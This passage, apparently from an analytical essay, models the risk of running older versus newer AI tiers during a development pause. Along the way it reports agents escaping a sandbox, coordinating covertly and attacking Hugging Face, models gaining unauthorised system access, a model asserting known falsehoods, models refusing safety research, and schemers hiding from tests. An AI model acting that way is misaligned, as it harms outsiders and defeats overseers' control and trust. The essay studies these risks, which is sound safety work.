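Also in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed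 to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The agents shared information and a goal, so this should not be counted as 700 separate incidents. A misbehaviour rate per run does not account for the possibility that hundreds of copies will act together. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it. In the insurance model, the break-in was a loss that reduced the reserve but did not cause ruin.

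OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months:

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI stopped | Some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | September 20 to October 1 |

The September pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

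OpenAI also said that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer running a fast, dangerous tier would need a switch like this for the periods when people are checking results.

Both pauses were far shorter than those in the earlier examples. Over 11 days, a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month adds up to less than 0.2 percent. Even halving such a pause would reduce the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have little reason to accept a more dangerous model for its speed.

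### How often, how much harm, and how likely ruin is

A misbehaviour rate is only one ingredient of a tier's hazard, which is the number of incidents a month times p, the fraction of them that are irrecoverable. If a model does n tasks a month and misbehaves in a fraction a of them, then

h = n × a × p.

Tests of conduct estimate a. The value of p depends on how much harm a model could do, how well it is contained and how quickly people respond. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a developer replaces an older tier with one that misbehaves a tenth as often but does more damage each time.

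| | Older tier | Newer tier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misbehaviour rate | 3% | 0.3% |
| Incidents a month | 300 | 30 |
| Chance that an incident is irrecoverable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tier hazard a month | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The tenfold improvement in conduct gives the newer tier no advantage in hazard here. If the newer tier also did four times as many tasks, its monthly hazard would be 0.12 percent. The two tiers would still have the same hazard per task, but the newer one would finish sooner, so any background hazard would make it the safer choice.

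A tenfold rise in p can come from a much smaller rise in the average damage per incident. Suppose ruin happens when the damage from a single incident exceeds some fixed amount, and damage follows the exponential distribution used earlier. A 20 percent increase in average damage then raises the chance of exceeding that amount from one in a million to one in 100,000. With the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution from the same discussion, average damage has to roughly triple to have the same effect. The exponential figure is smaller because the chance of extreme damage falls so steeply as the amount grows that stretching the whole distribution slightly raises that chance a lot.

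According to The Decoder, AISI similarly warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, especially at offensive hacking, even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

Some evidence suggests that p was very low for earlier models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled before the July incidents, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in those cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. Some cases approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a copy running outside its developer's control. METR thought those agents were far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious than the catalogue would have suggested, although people still contained it.

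None of the published rates is a hazard rate, and converting any of them into one would require an estimate of p, which nobody has. The rates also have different units. Anthropic's sandbox figures are per scenario, in scenarios built to tempt the model, while AISI's are per run with safeguards off. Anthropic also reported that one kind of misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. That is a much smaller figure than the others, but at a million outputs a month it could still mean up to 100 cases.

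The incidents that testers count may also be a poor measure of the hazard from scheming. Anthropic found that in the Mythos 5.1 cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. A scheming model would have reason to misbehave very rarely and wait for an occasion that mattered, so its measured rate could be close to zero even if its hazard was high. Training that makes models less reckless lowers the rates in these tests, but it doesn't necessarily make scheming less likely.

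### A longer record or better training

People have had more time to discover an older model's faults, but that helps only if they have looked for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the generation that Wen and colleagues used as a safety researcher. The incident was therefore missing from that model's record for about seven months.

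Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search like this makes an older model's record stronger evidence, and a developer can't do it for a model that has barely run. Monitoring has gaps elsewhere too. METR reported in October that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside researchers began testing its internal monitoring in the summer.

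A model's track record also covers only the conditions it has run in. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the most relevant test for a pause, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four models it covered. That is better evidence for using those models than years of good behaviour in customer service. But two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety research, and a model gets no work done on the tasks it refuses, however trustworthy it is.

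Better training can matter more than a few extra months of track record. If AISI's scenarios are representative, a developer that went back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 for safety would have chosen a model that attacked outsiders 200 times as often. Test awareness may explain part of that difference, but a developer would need strong grounds to believe it explains all of it. A rule that permits only models above a certain age could force developers to make this choice.

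Training doesn't improve every kind of conduct at once, though. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. In a model that reports on its successor's safety, that fault might matter more than a tendency to attack strangers in hacking challenges.

A developer can also try to use an older model's record as evidence that a newer one is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It acknowledges that this case is limited because relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may be more aware of tests than Anthropic believes. The jump from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5 suggests that at least the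 rate of misbehavior can change suddenly.

Going back two steps may therefore be safer than going back one. Opus 4.8 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 and could probably do less damage, and Chen and colleagues have already shown that it can do some kinds of safety research. Its test results are worse than those of Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 but more believable, because the newer models' clean scores are reliable only if those models behave the same way when they don't suspect a test. A developer could also give Opus 4.8 the newer alignment training. The retrained model would still have limited abilities, but part of the original's record would no longer apply to it, so the developer would have to test it again before using it for safety research.

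## Expert judgements of the acceptable risk and the right stopping point

Tests and incidents don't provide a hazard rate, so every proposal about which models to use or how much danger to allow rests on judgement. The most specific proposals come from a small group of forecasters and safety researchers, several of whom have worked together.

### A minimum age for models that do AI research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published draft rules that the US government could impose. One would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The draft came about a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development.

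A model barred from doing AI research can't sabotage it or make its successor share its goals, so the rule delays when a newly capable model could do either. The rule would have its largest effect if AI progress became very fast, which is when the group thinks slowing down matters most. People who doubt that progress will ever be that fast may accept the rule more readily, since they would expect it to change little.

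The group would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as safety research, and if that proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, the group would drop the exemption. It also suggests reserving a share of computing power for safety research and making companies publish the code and results, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.

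With the exemption, the rule lets the developer choose which tier to use for safety research. Without it, the developer has to use an older tier, but for at most the first nine months of a pause. No new models arrive during a pause, so by then every existing model is old enough.

Suppose the three invented tiers again have 24 units of research to finish, and that the newest finished training on the day the pause began and the middle one nine months earlier. Under the rule, the middle tier can start at once and completes the work in eight months, before the newest becomes available. At a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month, the middle tier is the best choice even without the rule. At 2 percent a month, the rule raises the probability of ruin from 11 to 16 percent. If the middle tier was only three months old when the pause began, the developer has to start with the oldest and switch after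 six months. At a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month, this delay raises the probability of ruin from 5.4 to 7.1 percent.

Anthropic adopted a much weaker version in November. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. Safety and security staff can use the new model immediately, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter.

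Both rules therefore treat safety research as an acceptable early use of a new model. That makes sense if the main worry is AI speeding up its own development, but less sense if the worry is sabotage, because a scheming model would have at least as much reason to interfere with research meant to detect scheming as with other work.

### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, once outside assessors are ready to estimate it. It gives the example of capping each company at 1 percent existential risk a month. The number comes from the illustrative guesses behind Gan's main scenario, in which development takes 18 months at full speed and safety cases reduce the chance of AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The group also assumes there are three frontier companies.

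These inputs give a hazard of roughly 1 percent a month for each company. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Dividing that among three companies gives 0.17 each, and dividing again by 18 months gives 0.95 percent a month.

But development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regime is supposed to slow it down. If the regime adds a year, as Gan assumes in his simulations, the same 40 percent allows each company only 0.57 percent a month. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 30 months would together reach a 59 percent probability of takeover.

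The 40 percent risk is the group's estimate of the best the US could do alone, not a level the group considers acceptable. The group would tighten the cap if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. The acceptable tier hazard, h*, likewise rises with background hazard.

The group calls its own threshold enormously high and compares it with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. At that rate, an aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 1,100 years to accumulate the 1 percent risk that the threshold allows an AI company in a month. The AI limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome it covers is much worse.

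The comparison shows how dangerous the group thinks AI development is, but a developer can't apply the aviation limit directly to its choice of tier. An airline can ground an unsafe aircraft at almost no risk to anyone, but a developer can't avoid risk in the same way because background hazard continues even if it switches off every model.

A 1 percent cap might not constrain the choice of tier much. In Gan's simulation, the laboratory's first model has a hazard of about 0.24 percent a month, so a developer that paused then could run its newest model and stay well under the cap. The AI Futures Project expects risk to be lower early on and would set the maximum above the 1 percent average to leave room for later stages. If several tiers qualify, the developer still has to compare their hazard per unit of research. The AI Futures Project also concedes that assessments of near-term risk may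 not reward long-term safety research, in which case finishing that research sooner would not count in a tier's favour.

Still, a risk cap would work better than a minimum age if a company caught its model trying to make the next model share its goals. The group thinks the company should then withdraw the model and wait until it has good safeguards. A risk cap encourages this because withdrawing the model lowers the company's assessed risk. A minimum age doesn't, because it allows the model to do AI research once it is nine months old, whatever it has done.

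### Stopping at the least capable AI that could take over

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's larger plan, describes a verified deal between the US and China under which superintelligence arrives only in 2040. An alignment roadmap by two of its authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, covers a situation with much less time, in which a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors and is willing to use some of that lead for safety. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows it.

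By default, they would have the company keep developing until it has an AI just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work if people could trust it. The company would then pause and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy and better at safety work, before handing the work over to it. It would have to keep some of the lead, because the AI will also need time to proceed carefully.

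The case for waiting until then is that more capable models speed up safety research more, and that researchers learn more by studying them. It assumes that the existential risk before this point is fairly low, which depends on control techniques, such as monitoring and restricted access, that are meant to keep even a scheming model from doing serious harm. In Gan's estimates, the hazard of holding the current model reaches about 8 percent per month before development is complete, which weakens the case for a late stop.

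Greenblatt and Larsen would stop before the threshold in some circumstances. A company with a large lead can pause early and still have time to pause again at the threshold. Control might also fail before the threshold, and the point where that becomes likely would be a natural place to stop. But if the lead were short, they would accept some risk of losing control early to have more time for the final preparations. A developer who uses this reasoning to choose a tier is deliberately accepting a higher hazard now in exchange for a lower one later.

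They would go beyond the threshold without handing over if the company could reliably prevent scheming in stronger models but hadn't finished its other preparations, or if it needed stronger AI for a different plan, such as enhancing human intelligence. In a more desperate case, the company keeps training stronger models and its safety team can't stop it. The team might then have to wait for those models before it could complete even basic preparations.

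Using stronger models would also make sense if the models' ability were limiting the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen currently expect human understanding to be the limit. In that case, a smarter model would produce results faster than people could follow them, and the company would have to hold it back until people had caught up and confirmed that the research was right.

This is the case in the earlier formula for useful research where output x exceeds C, the amount reviewers can check. A developer in that position should run the safest tier that can keep its reviewers busy with work of the same quality.

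That tier may still have to be very capable. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that if taking over safety work requires conceptual research that is hard to verify, and AI is comparatively bad at such research, the first model good enough to do so may already have made AI research enormously faster. METR found in November that models couldn't design useful evaluations despite rapid progress on checkable tasks, which is an early sign of such a gap.

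### Whether models become useful or dangerous first

The roadmap's late stopping point works only if models can do a lot of safety research before they are too dangerous to run. Greenblatt and Larsen expect scheming to become a serious concern at about the point where AI triples the pace of AI research labour, which is also where they expect AI to become very useful for safety. If they are right, few models will be clearly both useful and harmless.

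In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks somebody would probably have an AI able to do alignment research for some time before any loss of control, because he expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be able to do that research as well as the best human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually if it wanted to build successors that shared its goals.

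This argument concerns only the AI's ability, and people would still have to get the AI to use that ability honestly. It also holds only if loss of control requires broad intelligence. But a model could be excellent at hacking, which is easy to practise and check, and still be poor at judging what an experiment implies about a future system. Current models show some of this pattern, although none of the 2026 attacks came close to a permanent loss of control.

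Some people in online discussions of when to pause hold the opposite view, that models will pose a significant risk before they speed up research much. They say that the harmlessness of current models is weak evidence that a model able to double the pace of the most important safety research would also be harmless. Their opponents reply that models have been improving faster at programming and mathematics than at covert sabotage, and that misalignment hasn't risen predictably with capability.

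That reply predates the incidents of 2026, and AISI's tests support only part of it. Misconduct still doesn't rise steadily with capability, but the reply also relied on there being no sudden jumps, and the rate of attempted attacks jumped with Mythos 5.

### What an early stop costs

A developer could stop well before it expects danger, in case danger comes sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen think stopping early would have almost no downside if security is so poor that rivals progress mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because a leader that slows down would also slow its rivals. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China in the same way, so it thinks an American lead of four to eight months would last about a year in a halt.

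All the group's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, a milestone that their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting it now would clearly be good in expectation, while others think that would be neutral or slightly good.

The main objection to stopping early is that research on weak models may not apply to strong ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, raises it against the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He argues that the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

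The loss from skipping generations could be large. Suppose a safety method has a one in four chance of failing at each new generation. A method that works on one model then has a 56 percent chance of still working two generations later, and a 32 percent chance after four. Developers can avoid much of this loss by testing each method on the newest model, even if they use an older one for the research.

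Some people who favour an earlier pause use the same objection to support their case. They argue that if a method has to be tested again on every new model, nobody knows whether it will work on the model after next, so a pause should be used to find methods that will keep working on later models. They compare this to designing an aircraft programme in 1930 and knowing in advance that it would never kill anyone. Such work might need more human thought and less help from frontier models. But the standard is extremely demanding, and a developer with a year to spend may have no realistic way to meet it.

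### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work and human researchers are scarce and slow. The first goal would be an AI that safely does this research at the level of top experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this AI first and then get its help with the rest.

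His doubts are mostly about checking the work. Experiments on alignment resemble ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to check because reviewers mostly have to think about it and see whether they agree, and experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work.

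He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Reviewers usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get a paper right, and less reason to assume this of an AI. This gives an older tier an advantage that throughput doesn't measure, if people have examined its record closely. Evidence that a model generally does honest research makes each of its results more credible, and reviewers can check more of them in the same time.

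The plan can fail even if the checking works. Alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on, and adapting models to it takes a lot of dedicated effort. Companies may give the work too little time, money or computing power. Carlsmith says he has no fancy answer to these problems, which is partly why he also supports slowing capabilities development.

In a later essay about that kind of restraint, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that the strictest pauses could also stop the alignment research they are meant to make time for. A pause that permits this research has to permit running some models, so someone has to choose which ones.

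He also questions the belief that rivals will always race. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has reason to rush too, but if it expects restraint, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points. Background hazard from rivals may therefore depend on what they expect the pausing country to do, so a credible pause could lower it.

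Carlsmith also lists serious drawbacks. International restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and progress that builds up during a pause could arrive all at once afterwards. He accepts that these drawbacks might outweigh the benefits of some real-world restraint even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

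Amodei says he changed his mind in September about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of compromised computers. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even another year or two before models reach critical levels.

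Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Lotz reports that he considers this a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

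Amodei also objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and the right choices can make it very small. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a tier's hazard as a permanent property of the model. The formulas here need only an estimate of the hazard, h, under the safeguards the developer will actually use, and better safeguards lower h. But "very small" isn't a number, so a developer can't use it to judge whether its newest model is safe enough to be worth the speed.

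Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he wrote the first essay. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason not to let a company's executives set the hazard estimates that determine which model they may run, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

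### How much risk a year of delay is worth

People rarely say how much existential risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. In one online exchange, a participant put it at about 0.1 percent. Another replied that no government would knowingly accept that much and guessed that society would endorse about 0.01 percent.

The first participant then explained that most of the 0.1 percent reflected the danger of delay. The participant assumed that at least the US was already taking strong action on misalignment, and that there was about a 1 percent chance each year of some shock that would leave AI development in worse hands. If such a shock raised existential risk by ten percentage points on average, a year's delay would add 0.1 percentage points. Without shocks, the participant's figure fell to 0.002 percent, so very little of the original tolerance came from impatience for the benefits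 of AI.

The oldest of the invented tiers would be the best choice under all three figures. Moving to the middle tier saves 16 months but adds about 1.1 percentage points of risk from the model. At 0.1 percent a year, waiting those 16 months adds only 0.13 points. A developer that chooses the middle tier has to believe that waiting is at least eight times as dangerous as that participant thought. This could be true in a race between companies, where nobody is taking the strong action that the participant assumed.

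The participants also discussed whether governments' behaviour reveals how much risk they would accept. Governments seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. That may only show that people are less troubled by risks they already live with. For example, a person might refuse to add a 0.1 percent risk to gain a year, but also refuse to wait a year to remove a 0.1 percent risk. A developer can be inconsistent in the same way when choosing a tier. If the newest model is already running, going back to an older one may feel like too long a delay, and if the older one is running, upgrading may feel reckless, even though the choice is the same in both cases.

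### How far estimates of takeover risk diverge

Much of the spread in published estimates comes from different assumptions about how much effort goes into reducing the risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the plan with the most political support and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. The corresponding cumulative hazards are 0.07 and 1.39, a 19-fold difference within one person's estimates.

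Other differences are harder to reconcile. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Greenblatt and Larsen think takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even with a responsible company in the lead. This is partly because Amodei also wants laws binding the rest of the industry, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen assume in their roadmap that competitors keep racing. But they probably also disagree with him about how hard alignment is, and no experiment has settled that question.

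Agreement between experts can mislead too. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent for development at full speed matches Greenblatt's 75 percent for almost no effort, but Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, so the two figures aren't independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the two would count as only about 1.1 independent estimates, by the formula used earlier for research results.

Experts may also mean different things by takeover. The AI Futures Project mentions late definitions, such as more than a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre. It leans towards the early ones because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late threshold is crossed. An assessor using an early definition would report a higher hazard than one using a late definition, even if both expected the same events.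 The group also notes that METR's risk report, one of the few assessments based on access to the companies, gives no numerical estimates.

Even a reliable estimate of the overall risk wouldn't determine which tier to run. Two assessors could both put the risk at 75 percent, while one attributes almost all of it to the final advance to superintelligence and the other attributes much of it to running existing models. The first would see little danger in using the newest model during a pause, and the second would have good reason to prefer an older one.

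Assessors would therefore help a developer more by estimating h for each tier under its actual safeguards, and the part of b that finishing sooner would avoid. These estimates needn't always be precise. With the three invented tiers, assessors who agreed on how dangerous the models were would all choose the middle tier, whether they put b at 0.1 or 0.8 percent a month.

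## What happens when the risk is misestimated

Nobody has measured a tier's hazard, so a developer has to choose its model using estimates that could easily be several times too high or too low. Only some errors of that size change which tier appears safest.

### How large an error changes the choice

This example uses the same three invented tiers, with 24 units of research and a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month. The estimated tier hazards could all be wrong by the same factor, perhaps because the assessors misjudged how quickly people would respond to an escape. The table shows the probability of ruin when each tier's true hazard is its estimate multiplied by that factor.

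| True hazard as a multiple of the estimate | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 18.1% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 23.2% | 40.5% | 83.7% |

If the factor is f, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.0048f for the oldest tier, 0.04 + 0.016f for the middle tier and 0.015 + 0.06f for the newest. The newest tier is therefore safest when f is below about 0.57, the middle tier when f is between about 0.57 and 7.1, and the oldest when f is above about 7.1.

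A developer running the middle tier could have underestimated the danger of its models sevenfold and still have picked the right tier. But if the models are only half as dangerous as it thought, it should have used the newest tier. The margin is larger for underestimates because the middle tier's hazard, 0.2 percent a month, is already about half the acceptable tier hazard, h*, given by the formula.

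The choice depends only on the ratio of tier hazard to background hazard (b), so overestimating b has the same effect as underestimating every model's danger. A developer that wanted to justify running its newest model could exaggerate the threat from rivals. Claiming a background hazard of 0.9 percent a month instead of 0.5 percent would be enough.

Errors that affect a single tier affect the ranking more. If the assessors are right about the other two tiers, the middle tier loses its lead once its hazard is 2.2 times the estimate. The newest tier takes the lead if its true hazard is below 1.37 percent a month, about a third less than the estimate. The oldest tier would come last even if its hazard were zero, so no error in its hazard estimate can make it the best choice. An error in safety productivity, the unknown that mattered most in Gan's simulations, doesn't affect the ranking if it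 is the same for every tier.

### The cost of running the wrong tier

With a continuous range of tiers, any error in the risk estimate leads to a slightly wrong choice, and we can calculate its effect. The developer aims for a tier hazard of h* = b/(η − 1), however dangerous it believes its models are. If they are four times as dangerous as it believes, it runs a model with an actual hazard of 4h*.

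Let c be the true hazard of the chosen tier divided by h*, and write a for 1/η. Tier hazard rises in proportion to r^η, so throughput rises in proportion to h^a. The formula for h* also gives b = h*(1 − a)/a, so the total monthly hazard of the chosen tier is

ch* + b = (h*/a)(1 − a + ac).

At c = 1 this is h*/a, so the error multiplies the monthly hazard by 1 − a + ac. It also multiplies throughput by c^a. The cumulative hazard, relative to the lowest possible, is therefore

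(1 − a + ac)/c^a.

| Hazard of the chosen tier | Extra cumulative hazard if η = 1.5 | If η = 2 | If η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of h* | 86% | 74% | 51% |
| A quarter of h* | 26% | 25% | 19% |
| Half of h* | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Twice h* | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Four times h* | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Ten times h* | 51% | 74% | 86% |

When η is 2, a fourfold error in either direction raises cumulative hazard by 25 percent. When η is above 2, running a model that is too dangerous adds more cumulative hazard than running one that is too safe. With η at 3, a model with a tenth of the ideal hazard takes only 2.2 times as long to do the work, so excess caution adds fairly little cumulative hazard. With η at 1.5, it takes 4.6 times as long, and excess caution is the worse mistake.

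Inventory costs follow the same curve. Ordering in larger batches raises a shop's storage costs but lowers its delivery costs. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* (Dobson, 1988) showed that the extra cost from uncertain inputs grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty. The same result holds for choosing a tier when η is 2. Suppose the developer knows only that its models' danger lies within a sixteenfold range. If it chooses the tier suited to the geometric middle of that range, its estimate of the danger is off by at most a factor of four, and the probability of ruin is at most 25 percent above its minimum.

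Getting η wrong also usually adds little risk. A developer that assumes η is 2 when it is 3 picks a tier with twice the ideal hazard and takes on 6 percent more total risk than necessary. The error matters more when η is close to 1, because the ideal hazard grows without limit as η approaches 1. If η is actually 1.1, a developer that assumes 2 runs a model with a tenth of the ideal hazard and takes on 47 percent more total risk than necessary.

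### Why underestimates still do more harm

The formula compares a developer's choice with the best choice available in the same situation, but that situation may be far worse than the developer thought. Suppose η is 2 and the developer expects a cumulative hazard of 0.05, which is a 4.9 percent chance of ruin.

| Developer's error | Actual probability of ruin | Probability with the right tier |
|---|---|---|
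| Models ten times as dangerous as estimated | 24.0% | 14.6% |
| Models a tenth as dangerous as estimated | 2.7% | 1.6% |

The cumulative hazard is 74 percent above the minimum in both rows, but underestimating the risk adds more than nine percentage points to the probability of ruin, while overestimating it adds about one. Most of the increase from 4.9 to 24.0 percent would have happened even with the right tier, so a developer can choose a tolerable model and still be badly wrong about whether to run the programme.

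The overcautious developer is also less likely to discover its error, because it ends up safer than it expected and sees no sign that a faster model would have been safer still.

### A discount for uncertainty

Because mistakes do more harm when the models turn out to be dangerous, an unsure developer should aim below h*. When the total risk is small, the probability of ruin is close to the cumulative hazard, W(h + b)/r, which rises linearly with h. Its average over the possible values of h depends only on the mean of h, so the developer should choose the tier whose mean hazard is h*.

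The mean can be much higher than an expert's best guess. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. The hazard is then lognormal, and its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, the value it is equally likely to be above or below. The median hazard that the developer should aim for is therefore

h* × e^(−σ²/2).

In the next table, a typical error of a factor of three means σ = ln 3, so there is about a two in three chance that the true value is between a third of the median and three times the median. The last column shows the loss from aiming for a median of h* instead, with η = 2.

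| Typical error | Mean divided by median | Median to aim for | Extra expected hazard without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.3 | 0.79h* | 1% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.8 | 0.55h* | 5% |
| Factor of 5 | 3.7 | 0.27h* | 22% |
| Factor of 10 | 14 | 0.07h* | 101% |

The discount depends heavily on what "a factor of ten" means. Nuclear engineers often quote an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of ten corresponds to a σ of only 1.4, in which case the developer should aim for 0.38h* instead of 0.07h*. Assessors and developers who didn't agree on a definition could end up with targets more than fivefold apart.

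Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, warned that reactor analysts usually reported medians, which can't correctly be added to get a total risk. A developer could make the same mistake by adding separate estimates for escape, sabotage and misuse. If each has a median of 0.05 percent a month and a typical error of a factor of ten, the medians add up to 0.15 percent a month, but the means add up to 2.1 percent.

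Half Kelly, in which gamblers halve their stake because they are unsure of their edge, looks like a similar precaution. Halving h* is the right correction when the typical error is a factor of about 3.2. If the typical error is a factor of ten, halving isn't nearly enough, at least while total risk is small. As in betting, nobody should apply the correction twice, so a developer whose assessors already report mean hazards should aim for h* itself.

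### When the total risk is not small

A probability can't exceed one, so extremely high hazards add less to the average risk than you would expect from the mean hazard. The next table uses the three invented tiers again, on the assumption that all their hazards share one unknown factor with a median of 1 and a typical error of ten.

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin if the estimates are exact | 11.7% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
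| Ruin calculated from the mean hazards | 17.1% | 23.4% | 57.9% |
| Ruin averaged over the whole distribution | 14.7% | 12.5% | 20.6% |

The mean hazards are 14 times the medians. The middle tier is no longer the best choice at hazards that high, so a developer that used the means would switch to the oldest tier. The full calculation still favours the middle tier, because a large part of the mean comes from cases in which the choice hardly matters. If the hazards are 1,000 times the medians, for example, ruin is almost certain with either tier.

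With only a tenth as much research to do, the discount works as intended, and the oldest tier has a slightly lower probability of ruin than the middle tier (1.8 percent against 2.0 percent). The amount of research didn't affect the choice of tier when the hazards were known, but it can when they are uncertain.

In *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, Strigini and Wright (2014) proved a general version of this for safety-critical systems. For a given mean failure rate, a system is least likely to survive when there is no uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a tier is equally likely to have no hazard or a hazard of 2 percent a month. Over 24 months its probability of ruin is half of 38 percent, or 19 percent. A tier with a known hazard of 1 percent a month, the same mean, has a 21 percent probability of ruin. Over ten years the probabilities are 45 and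 70 percent.

The gap opens because survival is evidence that the uncertain tier is not the dangerous kind. After 24 months without ruin, the chance that it is dangerous has dropped from 50 to 38 percent, and its expected hazard from 1 to 0.76 percent a month. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites the general result that the overall failure rate of a mixture of two exponential distributions keeps falling towards the lower of the two rates.

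The mean is therefore safe to use when stating a tier's risk, because any error overstates the risk. It is less safe for ranking tiers. In one of Strigini and Wright's examples, a system with a mean failure probability of 1 in 100 per use is almost ten times less likely to fail over 1,000 uses than one with a mean of 1 in 10,000. This is because the first system is almost certainly perfect, with a small chance of being useless, while the second is consistently mediocre.

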